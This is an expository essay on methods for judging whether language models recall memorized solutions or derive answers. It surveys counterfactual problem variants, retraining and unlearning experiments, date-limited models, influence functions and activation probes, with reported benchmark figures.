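Suppose a student who memorized 17 × 24 = 408 is asked for 17 × 26, which is 442. An answer of 432 looks like a slip in the addition, while an answer of 408 looks like memory. To tell these errors apart, an evaluator has to record which wrong answer the student gave.

A *counterfactual variant* is a familiar-looking problem changed so that the old answer is wrong. If a model gives the old answer anyway, the original problem has probably influenced it. Whether that influence was retrieval depends on what else could have led the model to that answer.

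### Addition in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 kinds of task, changing one of the usual assumptions in each. They swapped the knights and bishops in chess, for example, and asked for sums in bases other than 10.

In base 9 the digits run from 0 to 8, and "10" means nine. To add 14 and 17, a solver adds 4 and 7 to get eleven, which is one nine and two left over. The solver writes 2, carries 1, and adds 1 + 1 + 1 to get 3, so the answer is 32. The old answer is 31, the sum of 14 and 17 in base 10. An answer of 22 would suggest that the solver forgot to carry.

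Some models' accuracy fell from nearly perfect in base 10 to nearly zero in another base. To check that the models had understood the instruction, Wu, Qiu and colleagues asked them which number comes next, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed comprehension checks like this one across the 11 tasks. All four models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, although 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Familiarity explains this pattern better than difficulty does, though the researchers accept that no two bases are exactly equally hard.

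A model that answers 31 may have recalled the sum, or it may have ignored the base and added correctly in base 10. The old answer can therefore come from following a habitual procedure as well as from recalling a stored result.

### Old answers in mathematics

In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) counted how often models gave the old answer to a changed problem. Twelve PhD students wrote two variants of each of 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. The original method still solves the simple variant but not the hard one, and both have new answers. OpenAI's o1-mini solved 94.3% of the originals, 95.0% of the simple variants and 78.5% of the hard ones. The hard variants require more mathematics, so the lower score is only weak evidence that the model had memorized the original solutions. The table shows how often wrong answers to the hard variants matched the old answers.

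| Model | Wrong answers | Same as the old answer | Old answers as a share of all 279 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 60 | 9 (15.0%) | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 61 | 10 (16.4%) | 3.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 92 | 13 (14.1%) | 4.7% |
| GPT-4o | 169 | 14 (8.3%) | 5.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 171 | 13 (7.6%) | 4.7% |

Old answers made up less than 10% of errors on the hard variants for all but the first three of these models. Huang and colleagues found only one old answer where the model repeated its response to the original problem word for word. They conclude that plain recitation was not the main reason for the old answers.

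Memory can also cause errors in which the model doesn't repeat the old answer. One original problem asks for every integer that satisfies an equation, and its hard variant changes the equation and asks only for the smallest. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but gave both solutions, 10 and 13, instead of just 10. The old answer was 5, so counting repeats of the old answer would miss this error. The researchers think the model remembered what the original asked for, though carelessness could have the same effect. After inspecting 20 errors by hand, they estimated that memory in this broader sense caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's.

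A solver can also reach the old answer without any memory of the original problem. In another problem, ten people sit around a table, and the solver must find the probability that three chosen at random are sitting together. The answer is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must sit next to both the first and the third. Only two of the six ways to arrange three people sitting together meet this condition, so the answer falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated the condition as requiring only that the three sit together, and answered 1/12.

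Anyone who overlooked the order would make the same mistake, even if they had never seen the original. The earlier invented example used a 5% chance that a model deriving its answer would give the old one. For this variant the chance could be much higher, which would make the old answer much weaker evidence of retrieval. Evaluators should work out which answers the likely mistakes would produce and avoid variants where one of those answers is the old one.

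Models do far worse on altered versions of easy problems. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RoR-Bench, which includes 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese, mostly at primary-school level. In one original problem, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the solver must say when they meet. In the altered version, the cars drive away from each other, so they never meet. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 86.5% on the originals to 22.7% on the altered problems, and o1's fell from 86.1% to 29.9%.

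The altered problems are also simple, so difficulty is unlikely to explain drops of this size. But Yan and colleagues marked each answer only as right or wrong, so we can't tell how many of the wrong answers were the old ones. Thirty-two of the altered problems have no solution, such as one that asks which way the smoke from an electric locomotive blows. DeepSeek-R1 handled 3.1% of these correctly and o1 13.8%. The models may have failed these because they tend to answer every question as if it had a solution, rather than because they recalled a particular answer.

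### Altered riddles and memory of the originals

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) tested whether models made more mistakes on altered riddles when they remembered the originals better. They collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the answer no longer depended on a trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, and Sunday is just a day. In another original, the safest of three doors is the one hiding a lion that hasn't eaten for three years, because the lion must be dead. In the altered version the lion hasn't eaten for three days, and the safest door is the first, which leads to an empty room.

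Nine models each answered both versions of every riddle ten times, giving 5,400 responses. The prompt asked for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, and the researchers report not using any model's extended reasoning mode. A hundred people each answered three original riddles and three altered ones, with no time limit.

| | Correct on originals | Correct on altered riddles | Used a trick interpretation on altered riddles |
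|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% | 49.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 11.6% |

Among the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% relied on a trick. That figure may include new tricks the models invented as well as old answers. It also leaves out answers that used the old trick but were marked correct. For example, an answer to the altered cowboy riddle could call the horse Sunday and still be correct, as long as the cowboy left on a Monday.

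The human scores show that the altered riddles are not especially confusing. The comparison is less useful for judging how memory affects people, because the researchers excluded the eight responses from people who already knew the riddle. The models had probably seen most of the riddles, and people who also knew them might have made the same mistake.

To measure how well models remembered the riddles, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Other researchers had run a similar test with truncated mathematics problems. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each completed 13 of the 30 riddles almost exactly. All nine models could complete a well-known riddle about an echo, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete.

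The researchers then compared how well a model recalled a riddle with how often it answered each version correctly, adjusting for differences in overall scores between models and between riddles. When recall was higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the odds of a correct answer were 1.43 times as high for the original riddle and 0.76 times as high for the altered version.

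For example, multiplying the odds by 1.43 raises an 80% chance of solving an original riddle (odds of 4 to 1) to about 85% (5.7 to 1). Multiplying them by 0.76 lowers a 50% chance of solving the altered version to about 43%. Better recall of a riddle therefore went with more success on the original, where the remembered answer was right, and less success on the altered version, where it was wrong.

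This is better evidence of retrieval than a drop in accuracy. If the models that recalled more were just more capable, they should have done better on both versions, and if the alterations were just confusing, recall of the original should have made no difference. However, the effects are moderate, and the recall test measured memory of the riddle's wording rather than its answer. A model that remembers a riddle well can also more easily notice that the new version differs, and might take the difference for a mistake.

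### Other reasons for giving the old answer

A model that suspects a typo may deliberately answer the question it thinks the user meant to ask. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports this in the written reasoning of several models. One prompt stated that a puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, a famous problem about moving disks between pegs. A model took "not" for a typo and solved the Tower of Hanoi. This shows that the model recognized the original problem, but it could still have worked out the answer.

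Researchers can test whether a model repeats the old answer because it treats the change as a typing error by telling it that the question contains no errors. When Yan and colleagues did this and asked for a strictly literal reading, o1's score on the altered problems rose from 29.9% to 41.0%, and DeepSeek-R1's from 22.7% to 26.3%. Averaged over all the models, the gap between original and altered problems shrank only from 52 to 47 points. Jang and colleagues tried three such instructions with Qwen3-32B on altered AIME problems. Its accuracy rose from 29.6% to between 36.0% and 42.6%, still far below its 72.8% on the originals. Treating changes as typing errors therefore seems to explain some of the old answers but not most of them, unless the models kept doing so despite the instructions.

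Another possibility is that the form of the question triggers a habit. Most riddles on the internet have a trick, so a model may look for one in anything that resembles a riddle, even one it has never seen. The wording encourages this, since several of the altered riddles describe something ordinary and then ask how it is possible. *MedEinst* (2026) tests for a similar habit in medicine. It pairs cases so that a small change makes the habitual diagnosis wrong, and reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave that diagnosis anyway 60.9% of the time. A model can learn to associate certain symptoms with a disease from thousands of patients' records and textbooks, so this error doesn't require memory of any one case.

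An evaluator can help separate these explanations by testing the model on an unfamiliar problem that keeps the logic of the altered one but changes the setting, so that it no longer resembles the famous original. The table shows what should happen to the model's errors under each explanation.

| Why the model gets the altered problem wrong | Same logic in a new setting | Altered problem, with an assurance that it has no typing errors |
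|---|---|---|
| It recalls the solution to the original | Errors disappear | Errors remain |
| It suspects a typing error | Errors disappear | Errors disappear |
| It expects puzzles to have a trick | Errors remain if the new version still looks like a puzzle | Errors remain |
| It can't follow the altered logic | Errors remain | Errors remain |

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison with well-known puzzles. In one, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all become the same colour. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, the puzzle becomes trivial, because each purple one can meet a yellow one, and then every chameleon is maroon. The version in a new setting replaces the chameleons with football fans who change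 clubs when they meet.

The researchers had 64 puzzles in all three versions. The table gives the percentage that six of the nine models answered correctly.

| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version, familiar setting | Trivial version, new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
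| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 points. The football version still looks like a puzzle, so familiarity with the particular puzzle explains the difference better than a general expectation of tricks. GPT-4o recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 recovered only 9 of 27, so many of o1's errors must have other causes. The new versions may also have been slightly clearer, because o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted them and people then checked and edited them.

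Malek and colleagues also read the models' solutions to a larger set of 97 trivial puzzles in their familiar settings. In 22 cases, more than half of its roughly 39 wrong answers, o1 gave a solution almost identical to the original puzzle's. This share is much higher than in *MATH-Perturb*, perhaps because the original puzzles appear on many websites with their solutions.

Reading the solutions also revealed that some correct answers relied on recall. For the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 reused the original puzzle's argument about remainders, which proves that the chameleons can't all become the same color. With the new numbers, the argument no longer rules this out, and o1 concluded, correctly but without proof, that it must be possible.

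### Results on newer models

The evidence from 2025 is mixed on whether models that write out long reasoning before answering notice the change more often. Malek and colleagues found that such models generally did better on the trivial puzzles, and o3 did slightly better on them than on the originals. Jang and colleagues compared models with and without extended reasoning on their own set of altered puzzles, and most did worse with it. Qwen3-235B fell from 64.5% to 38.0% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 73.3% to 52.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to notice the change, but also to reject a simple reading.

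Work from 2026 is more favourable to reasoning models. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* (Nezhurina et al., 2026) found that they did clearly better than earlier models on variations of simple problems, though their results still varied widely between versions of equal difficulty. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) tested recent models on altered probability puzzles, and those that did not reason step by step did worst. One of the puzzles was based on the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant should normally switch doors after the host opens a losing one. In the altered version, not switching was better, but several models still recommended switching.

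*The Riddle Riddle* found that, without extended reasoning, the effect has become small in some recent models but remains large in others. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 97.7% of the original riddles correctly but only 34.6% of the altered ones, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% and 86.0%. None of these tests includes models as recent as GPT-6 Astra, so they can't show whether the effect persists in the strongest systems.

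Gemini 3.1 Pro completed as many of the original riddles from memory as Claude Opus 4.6 did. Its success on the altered versions shows that it usually detected when a memorized answer no longer applied. As models get better at detecting changes, avoiding the old answer becomes weaker evidence that they worked out the original problem.

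## Would the model have answered without having seen the solution?

An evaluator can test whether a model needed the published solution by training two models, one with the solution in its data and one without it, and giving both the original problem. If only the first model solves it, the solution made the difference. If both do, the first model didn't need the solution. Some formal definitions of copying in copyright use a similar comparison.

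### Training with and without the solution

A single pair of models isn't enough, because training is partly random and two runs on the same data can produce models that differ on many individual questions. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, therefore average over many models. Their measure, *counterfactual memorization*, adapts a definition that Feldman and Zhang had tested on image classifiers in 2020:

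mem(x) = (average performance on x of models trained with x) − (average performance on x of models trained without x)

Suppose researchers train 400 models, each on a random quarter of their data. About 100 of the models will have trained on a given problem and its solution. If 90 of those 100 answer the problem correctly, and 90 of the other 300 do, the score is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. For an easy exercise, the rates might be 98% and 95%, which gives a score of 0.03. Researchers can use the same 400 models to score every item in the data, so they don't have to train new models for each one.

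For each of three collections of text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters on random subsets of the collection. They scored each text by how much more accurately models predicted its next token when they had trained on that text than when they hadn't. Among news articles, an item printed in capital letters scored 0.65 and a report about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28. A notice about stock options scored only 0.04 because it followed a template that many other notices shared, so models that had never seen it could still predict most of it.

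The method requires training many models. When Zhang and colleagues ranked the articles by score, the rankings varied between small groups of models and became fairly stable only with about 96 models in each group. Removing items one at a time takes even more computation. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 short texts out of 1,024, with 50 repetitions to average out the noise. This took 2,550 training runs, which is practical only with very small models.

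An item can score low because models do well without training on it, because it is too hard for them to learn, or because they have seen another copy. Among roughly 38,000 news articles with near-duplicates, those with more copies tended to have lower scores (a correlation of −0.39). If hundreds of websites reprint a solution, each page could score close to zero even though the model has memorized the solution, so a fair test has to remove every copy at once.

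Evaluators usually want to know how training on a solution affects the answer to a test question, and the two are different texts. Zhang and colleagues measure this with the same subtraction, but they use performance on the second text instead of the first. Training on one newspaper's report about a book by the former Pope Benedict XVI raised accuracy on another newspaper's nearly identical report by 12 percentage points. For two differently worded reports about a recall of turkey meat, the gain was under 4 points. The strongest effects came from almost identical texts, but they suspected that larger models would also carry over content between texts with no wording in common.

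### Exposing a random set of problems

A cheaper experiment adds some problems to the training data and keeps comparable ones out. Schaeffer and colleagues varied the number of copies of a whole test set. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, instead varied how strongly training pushed the model to memorize. From each of five question-answering benchmarks they chose 50 questions at random, put them into the training data with their answers, and kept 950 others out. They trained models to minimize

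loss = (1 − α) × ordinary loss + α × sharpened loss

The sharpened loss penalizes a model more heavily for being unsure of the correct next token. Raising α from 0 to 1 adds pressure to memorize without changing the data or the architecture.

Across all 30 combinations of six models and five benchmarks, accuracy on the inserted questions rose with α, while accuracy on the other questions hardly changed. For GPT-2 Small, an old model with 124 million parameters, accuracy on the inserted questions from a school science set rose by about 16 percentage points over the full range of α. On the unseen questions from that set, the accuracy of DistilGPT2, an even smaller model, went from 43.6% to 43.1%. In the Knights and Knaves experiments, by contrast, fine-tuning improved the models' ability to solve the puzzles as well as teaching them answers, perhaps because all of the training puzzles used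 the same kind of logic.

Even the models with α at 0 had trained on the 50 questions repeatedly, so varying α can't show what they would have done without exposure. Comparing seen with unseen questions can show this on average, because the questions in the training data were chosen at random. But an average over 50 questions is imprecise, and it doesn't show whether a model would have answered a particular question without exposure.

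One of Zhang and Emami's supporting checks also seems to show the opposite of what they claim. It uses perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. As α rose, the perplexity of unseen text minus that of seen text shrank from 5.70 to 0.58. They take this as a sign of stronger memorization, but memorizing the seen text should have widened the gap.

### Removing a result by unlearning

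*Unlearning* is an attempt to remove particular material from a model that has already trained on it, usually through further training that makes the unwanted text less probable. In *Unlearning as Ablation*, Yang (2025) proposes using it to test whether models can make discoveries. The experimenter removes a known theorem or algorithm from the model, asks the model to find it again from permitted axioms and tools, and checks the result with a proof checker or a hidden set of tests.

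One of Yang's examples is the Knuth–Morris–Pratt algorithm, which finds a word in a long text without going back over characters it has already read. The material to be removed, which Yang calls the "forget-closure", includes the algorithm's name, paraphrases, code templates, equivalent formulations, lemmas that lead to the result, and chains of facts from which a model could reconstruct the algorithm. After the unlearning, the experimenter asks the model about each of these to check for any that remain, and tests whether a little more training brings the material back.

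Yang ran no experiments. Current methods would struggle to remove the algorithm from a model. Yang cites research in which models seemed to have forgotten material until the right prompt or a little further training restored it. A model that still holds a suppressed copy of the algorithm might recall it and seem to have rediscovered it.

Removing too much creates the opposite problem. Suppose the closure includes a lemma about repeated prefixes that anyone would need to invent the algorithm. A model that fails without the lemma may have lost its means of deriving the result, so its failure doesn't show that it had recalled the result before. Yang still reads failure as a sign that the knowledge "was never truly generative". The proposal includes a check on unrelated subjects, which would detect general damage but not the loss of a related skill. A better control would be to test the model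 on other string-searching problems of similar difficulty that it could solve before the unlearning.

### Leftover text that gives the result away

Leaving the solution out from the start avoids the problem of suppressed copies, but the rest of the data may still contain the result. For example, a theorem's proof may depend on one unusual construction. After the proof is published, other papers simplify the construction, lecture notes give it a name, and later proofs use it without explanation. A model trained on all of these, but not on the original paper, can learn the construction from them, and its success would look like derivation. Deleting everything that builds on the theorem would prevent this, but could also delete much of what the model needs to know about the field.

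A model can also learn simple facts when the sentences that support them are removed from its training data. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained one small model on English Wikipedia and another on a version without the sentences that supported facts the first model had learned. To remove the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, for instance, they would delete every sentence that mentioned both Warsaw and Poland. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one of the two, unless that name was very common. Of 3,221 facts with good support in Wikipedia, the first model had learned 20.5% and the second 17.3%.

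That small difference is the net result of larger losses and gains. The second model missed 261 of the roughly 660 facts that the first one got right, but it got about 160 others right that the first one had missed. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the gains to the multiple-choice format, since a model that has learned less about Warsaw is less likely to pick it as the Czech capital. But they trained each version only once, so some of the losses and gains may be random. The second model may have got the remaining 400 or so facts right because of related text, lucky guesses, or sentences that the filter missed because they used other names.

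A model can also learn a solution from text in another language. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) removed facts from Persian training text to test whether models could transfer them from English. It removed them at several levels, up to cutting every sentence that mentioned a fact's subject. A control removed random sentences, to separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing text. Anyone who removes a solution and sees accuracy fall needs a similar control.

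### Models trained only on text before a chosen date

A date limit on training data excludes a solution and everything that builds on it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) lists several families of date-limited models, including ChronoGPT, which has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. For a solution published in 2015, an evaluator could compare the versions from 2014 and 2016. The later version would also have been trained on the other text from the intervening period, so the evaluator should check whether it improved as much on similar problems that still had no published solution.

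The main drawback is that these models are weak. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the largest models with yearly cutoffs have 4 billion parameters. They would fail at most of the problems that interest evaluators, whether or not they had been trained on the solution.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. They call such models "contamination-free by construction" and tested whether these models could learn to program in Python from a few examples in the prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models solved some, but every correct solution was a single line or a small change to an example. In one case, the prompt contained a function that shifts each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the reverse function by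 changing a plus sign to a minus. Python did not exist in 1930, so this is good evidence of derivation, though of a very simple kind.

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Old books have modern introductions and footnotes, archives contain wrong dates, and AI systems that transcribe scanned pages sometimes insert modern facts. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

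Luo and colleagues, whose own model has a 1913 cutoff, look for leaks by measuring the probability a model assigns to descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Descriptions of events after the cutoff should be less probable than those of earlier events, and for the date-limited models they were. This test can reveal widespread leakage, but it could easily miss a single mathematical result in a misdated journal.

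Some researchers have tested whether a model trained only on text from before a famous discovery can make that discovery itself. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training a model on knowledge up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report that draws on *Nature*, describes a similar attempt by the independent researcher Michael Hla with a model limited to text from before 1900. When told about the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, the model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. However, it failed in most cases.

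Hla's prompts also included the elevator thought experiment that helped lead Einstein to general relativity, so even a success would have relied partly on hindsight. A failure shows little about current systems, which are far more capable than any model trained on 19th-century text.

### Estimating the effect of removal

Since retraining a large model is so expensive, researchers try to calculate what it would show. An *influence function* starts from the trained model and estimates how its output would change if one training document had counted for slightly more or less. If f is the log-probability of the model's answer, the formula is

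influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and L(x, θ) is the loss on training document x, which measures how badly the model predicts x. The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- ∇L(x, θ) is the gradient of the training example. It gives the change in the loss on x for a small increase in each weight.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the curvature matrix, also called the Hessian. H describes how sharply the loss on all the training data bends as the weights change. In directions where it bends sharply, the other documents hold the weights in place, so one document can't move them far.
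- ∇f(θ) is the gradient of the output. It gives the change in the log-probability of the answer for a small increase in each weight.

The minus sign is there because training moves the weights in the direction that reduces the loss.

In an invented model with two weights, suppose the document's gradient is (−2, −1), the output's gradient is (3, 1), and the curvature is 4 for the first weight and 0.5 for the second. Dividing the document's gradient by the curvature and reversing the sign gives a movement of (0.5, 2). The influence is then 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 2 = 3.5, so counting the document 0.01 more would raise the log-probability of the answer by about 0.035. Ignoring curvature would give 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. Most of that would come from the first weight, which can move very little without raising the loss on the other documents.

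*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) points out that the estimate applies to small changes in how much a document counts. Removing one page from trillions of tokens is a small change, but removing hundreds of copies of a solution may not be.

The curvature matrix has a row and a column for every weight. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store or invert. Researchers therefore use approximations such as EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers and builds two small matrices for each layer. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full curvature matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while each of the small ones has 16 million.

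As *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) explains, EK-FAC uses the two matrices to rotate a gradient into a new set of directions, rescales each direction by its estimated curvature, and rotates the result back. The "correction" in the name refers to estimating those curvatures from the gradients of individual examples, which is more accurate than deriving them from the two small matrices.

Even so, influence estimates are slow. In *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior*, Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues (2026) needed about an hour on 16 graphics processors to score 100,000 documents for one prompt, with a model of only a billion parameters.

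### Influence on factual and mathematical answers

Ruis and colleagues made their estimates with EK-FAC for two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions for each model, and a sample of 5 million documents containing about 2.5 billion tokens. For the mathematical questions, both models calculated slopes. The smaller one also did arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved linear equations.

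Unlike the answers to factual questions, the answers to mathematical ones rarely appeared in the 500 most influential documents. They did so in 7.4% of cases with the smaller model and never with the larger. A document's influence on one slope problem also tended to be similar to its influence on slope problems with other numbers, as we would expect if the models had learned a general procedure from such documents. Documents that showed how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger.

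Mathematical answers may be absent from the top 500 because the sample contained few of them. Ruis and colleagues searched part of the sample for such answers and found intermediate steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions but a complete answer for only one, though they expected that the search had missed some.

Ruis and colleagues discuss a related objection, that the models may rely on rare documents that the sample left out. They think this is unlikely because the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant and because simple subtraction and multiplication shouldn't depend on rare text. This reply is convincing for sums like (7 − 4) × 7 but wouldn't apply to a theorem with one published proof. They also accept that a model can retrieve an answer that appears often enough in its training data.

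### How far to trust influence estimates

The surest way to check an influence estimate is to retrain the model. When Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model without the most influential documents, accuracy fell more than when they removed the same number at random. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) uses a stricter check, comparing predicted losses with the actual losses of models trained on 100 random halves of a small data set. Both checks involve fine-tuning, where a model sees far less data than in its original training.

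Sindlinger and colleagues tested estimates for the original training. They took facts that a model knew only if it had trained on the supporting sentences, and checked whether the estimates ranked those sentences highly. With K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, only 19% of the Wikipedia sentences ranked in the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact. Another 66% mentioned just one, such as Paris without France. The best method they tried reached 26% on Wikipedia and 35% on a second collection. Results were better for grammar, with up to 86% for sentences like "There are few cars".

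So an influence estimate can easily miss the text that states an answer and pick out other text on the same subject. A solution's failure to rank highly is weak evidence that the model didn't use it. This problem casts less doubt on the contrast Ruis and colleagues found between facts and mathematics, because they used the same method for both. The contrast would be in doubt if the method were worse at detecting stored mathematical answers than stored facts, which researchers could test by planting some of each in the training data. The models in *Under the Influence* were much smaller than Command R, so the paper's percentages may not apply to Command R.

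There are also theoretical reasons for caution. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum, where the loss curves upwards in every direction, but developers normally stop training large models before that point. According to Sindlinger and colleagues, the standard ways of fixing the formula change what it estimates.

Anders and colleagues compared EK-FAC with BM25, a search method that scores documents by the words they share with a text, without using the model. For OLMo2-1B, the two methods shared 11% of their top 100 documents, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings. For a prompt about opening locked doors, BM25 ranked a document about Scrum, a way of organizing software projects, third, while EK-FAC ranked it 9,772nd. Influence estimates can therefore filter out some irrelevant matches, but only retraining could show which ranking is closer to what the model learned from.

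### When either route would have worked

Even perfect retraining cannot show whether a model retrieved a solution it could also have derived, because the retrained model would still answer correctly. Likewise, the student who had memorized that 17 × 24 = 408 but could also multiply would have written 408 even without the memory. Philosophers of causation call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had been absent.

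| How the original model answered | A model trained without the solution |
|---|---|
| Recalled the answer and couldn't have derived it | Fails |
| Recalled the answer but could have derived it | Succeeds |
| Derived the answer by a method found only in the solution | Fails |
| Derived the answer by methods found elsewhere | Succeeds |

Either result could occur whether the model recalled the answer or worked it out. The third row matters because a published solution can teach a method as well as an answer. A high influence estimate is ambiguous in the same way, since the pages about slopes had influence although the models probably weren't copying answers from them. An evaluator can check whether the solution has a similar influence on related problems with different answers, where a method should help but a stored answer should not. Even if the solution does help with those problems, the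 model may still have recalled the answer to the original one.

Counterfactual memorization can set limits on how often models retrieved an answer. In the first example, 90% of the models answered correctly with the solution in their data and 30% without it. At least 60 of every 100 exposed models therefore answered correctly because of the exposure. The other 30 that answered correctly could have retrieved the answer or worked it out. If the solution taught the models no reusable method, between 60% and 90% of the exposed models retrieved a correct answer. For the easy exercise, with rates of 98% and 95%, the same reasoning gives a range of 3% to 98%, which provides almost no information.

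The range gets wider as models improve. A system that can settle open conjectures could probably solve most published competition problems unaided. Removing the solutions from its training data would then rarely change its answers, even if it had been recalling many of them.

Removing the solution is more useful when the evaluator doesn't know whether the model could have derived the answer. Suppose, with invented rates, that after removal models can still give 50% of the answers they had retrieved and 90% of those they had derived. The likelihood ratio for retrieval over derivation is then 50/90, or about 0.56, if the model succeeds, and 50/10, or 5, if it fails. But if the problem depends on a trick that appears only in the published solution, models would lose most of their derived answers too, and a failure would be little evidence of retrieval.

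An evaluator who can retrain the model may learn more by altering the solution than by removing it. They could change the final answer in every copy, leave the method intact, and train the model again. If the model then gives the altered answer, it has very probably retrieved it, whereas a model that gives the correct answer has probably worked out at least the last steps, unless it picked up that answer from training text the evaluator missed. Wang, Li and colleagues did something similar when they trained models to associate questions with wrong answers.

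When the solution is altered rather than removed, the retrained model can still either recall an answer or work one out. But it might recall the altered answer and then correct the mistake. The experiment also shows only what the retrained model does, and the original model may have reached its answer differently.

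## Can measurements inside the model reveal the route?

An evaluator who has a model's weights can also look inside the original model while it answers. A language model passes each token through a stack of *layers*, usually a few dozen. It keeps a long list of activations for each token, and each layer updates the list. The activations after the last layer determine the next token.

Researchers can read these numbers or change them. To read them, they train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts some property from the activations. In an *intervention*, they alter activations or disable part of the model and see whether the output changes. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68. A probe might detect 68 in the activations, but the number could be there without affecting the answer. If replacing 68 with 78 changes the answer from 408 to 418, the model is using that number.

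### A direction that separates reasoning from recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a pattern of activations that distinguishes reasoning from recall in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o rate questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 0 for pure memory to 1 for pure reasoning. Questions above 0.5 joined a reasoning group, along with school arithmetic problems from a set called GSM8K. The rest joined a memory group, along with questions about facts. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each question and subtracted one average from the other:

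direction = (average activations on reasoning questions) − (average activations on memory questions)

We can picture the result as an arrow from the typical memory question to the typical reasoning question. In Llama 3 8B, a question's position along the arrow correlated strongly (0.84) with GPT-4o's rating. Programming exercises, which need both abilities, fell near the middle.

Adding a multiple of this direction to the activations improved the models' answers to reasoning questions. On the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, accuracy rose from 24.2% to 33.5% for Llama and from 29.2% to 44.7% for Gemma 2 9B. The gains on GSM8K were only 0.8 to 4.1 points. Shifting the activations the opposite way improved answers to memory questions, with Llama's accuracy rising from 41.1% to 48.3%. The direction therefore affects what the models do, but better answers don't show that a model has switched from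 retrieving to deriving. The shift could have made the model more likely to finish a calculation it had already begun.

One experiment by Hong and colleagues comes closer to comparing routes. It used GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 new versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers and answers. When the researchers suppressed the direction, accuracy fell more on the new versions than on GSM8K, where mild suppression slightly raised accuracy. They suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and answered partly from memory. If so, the intervention weakened derivation and left retrieval mostly intact. But the new numbers might also make the problems more sensitive to any disturbance, which the researchers could check by pushing the activations in a random direction. The result is also an average over many problems, so it doesn't show which answers the models retrieved.

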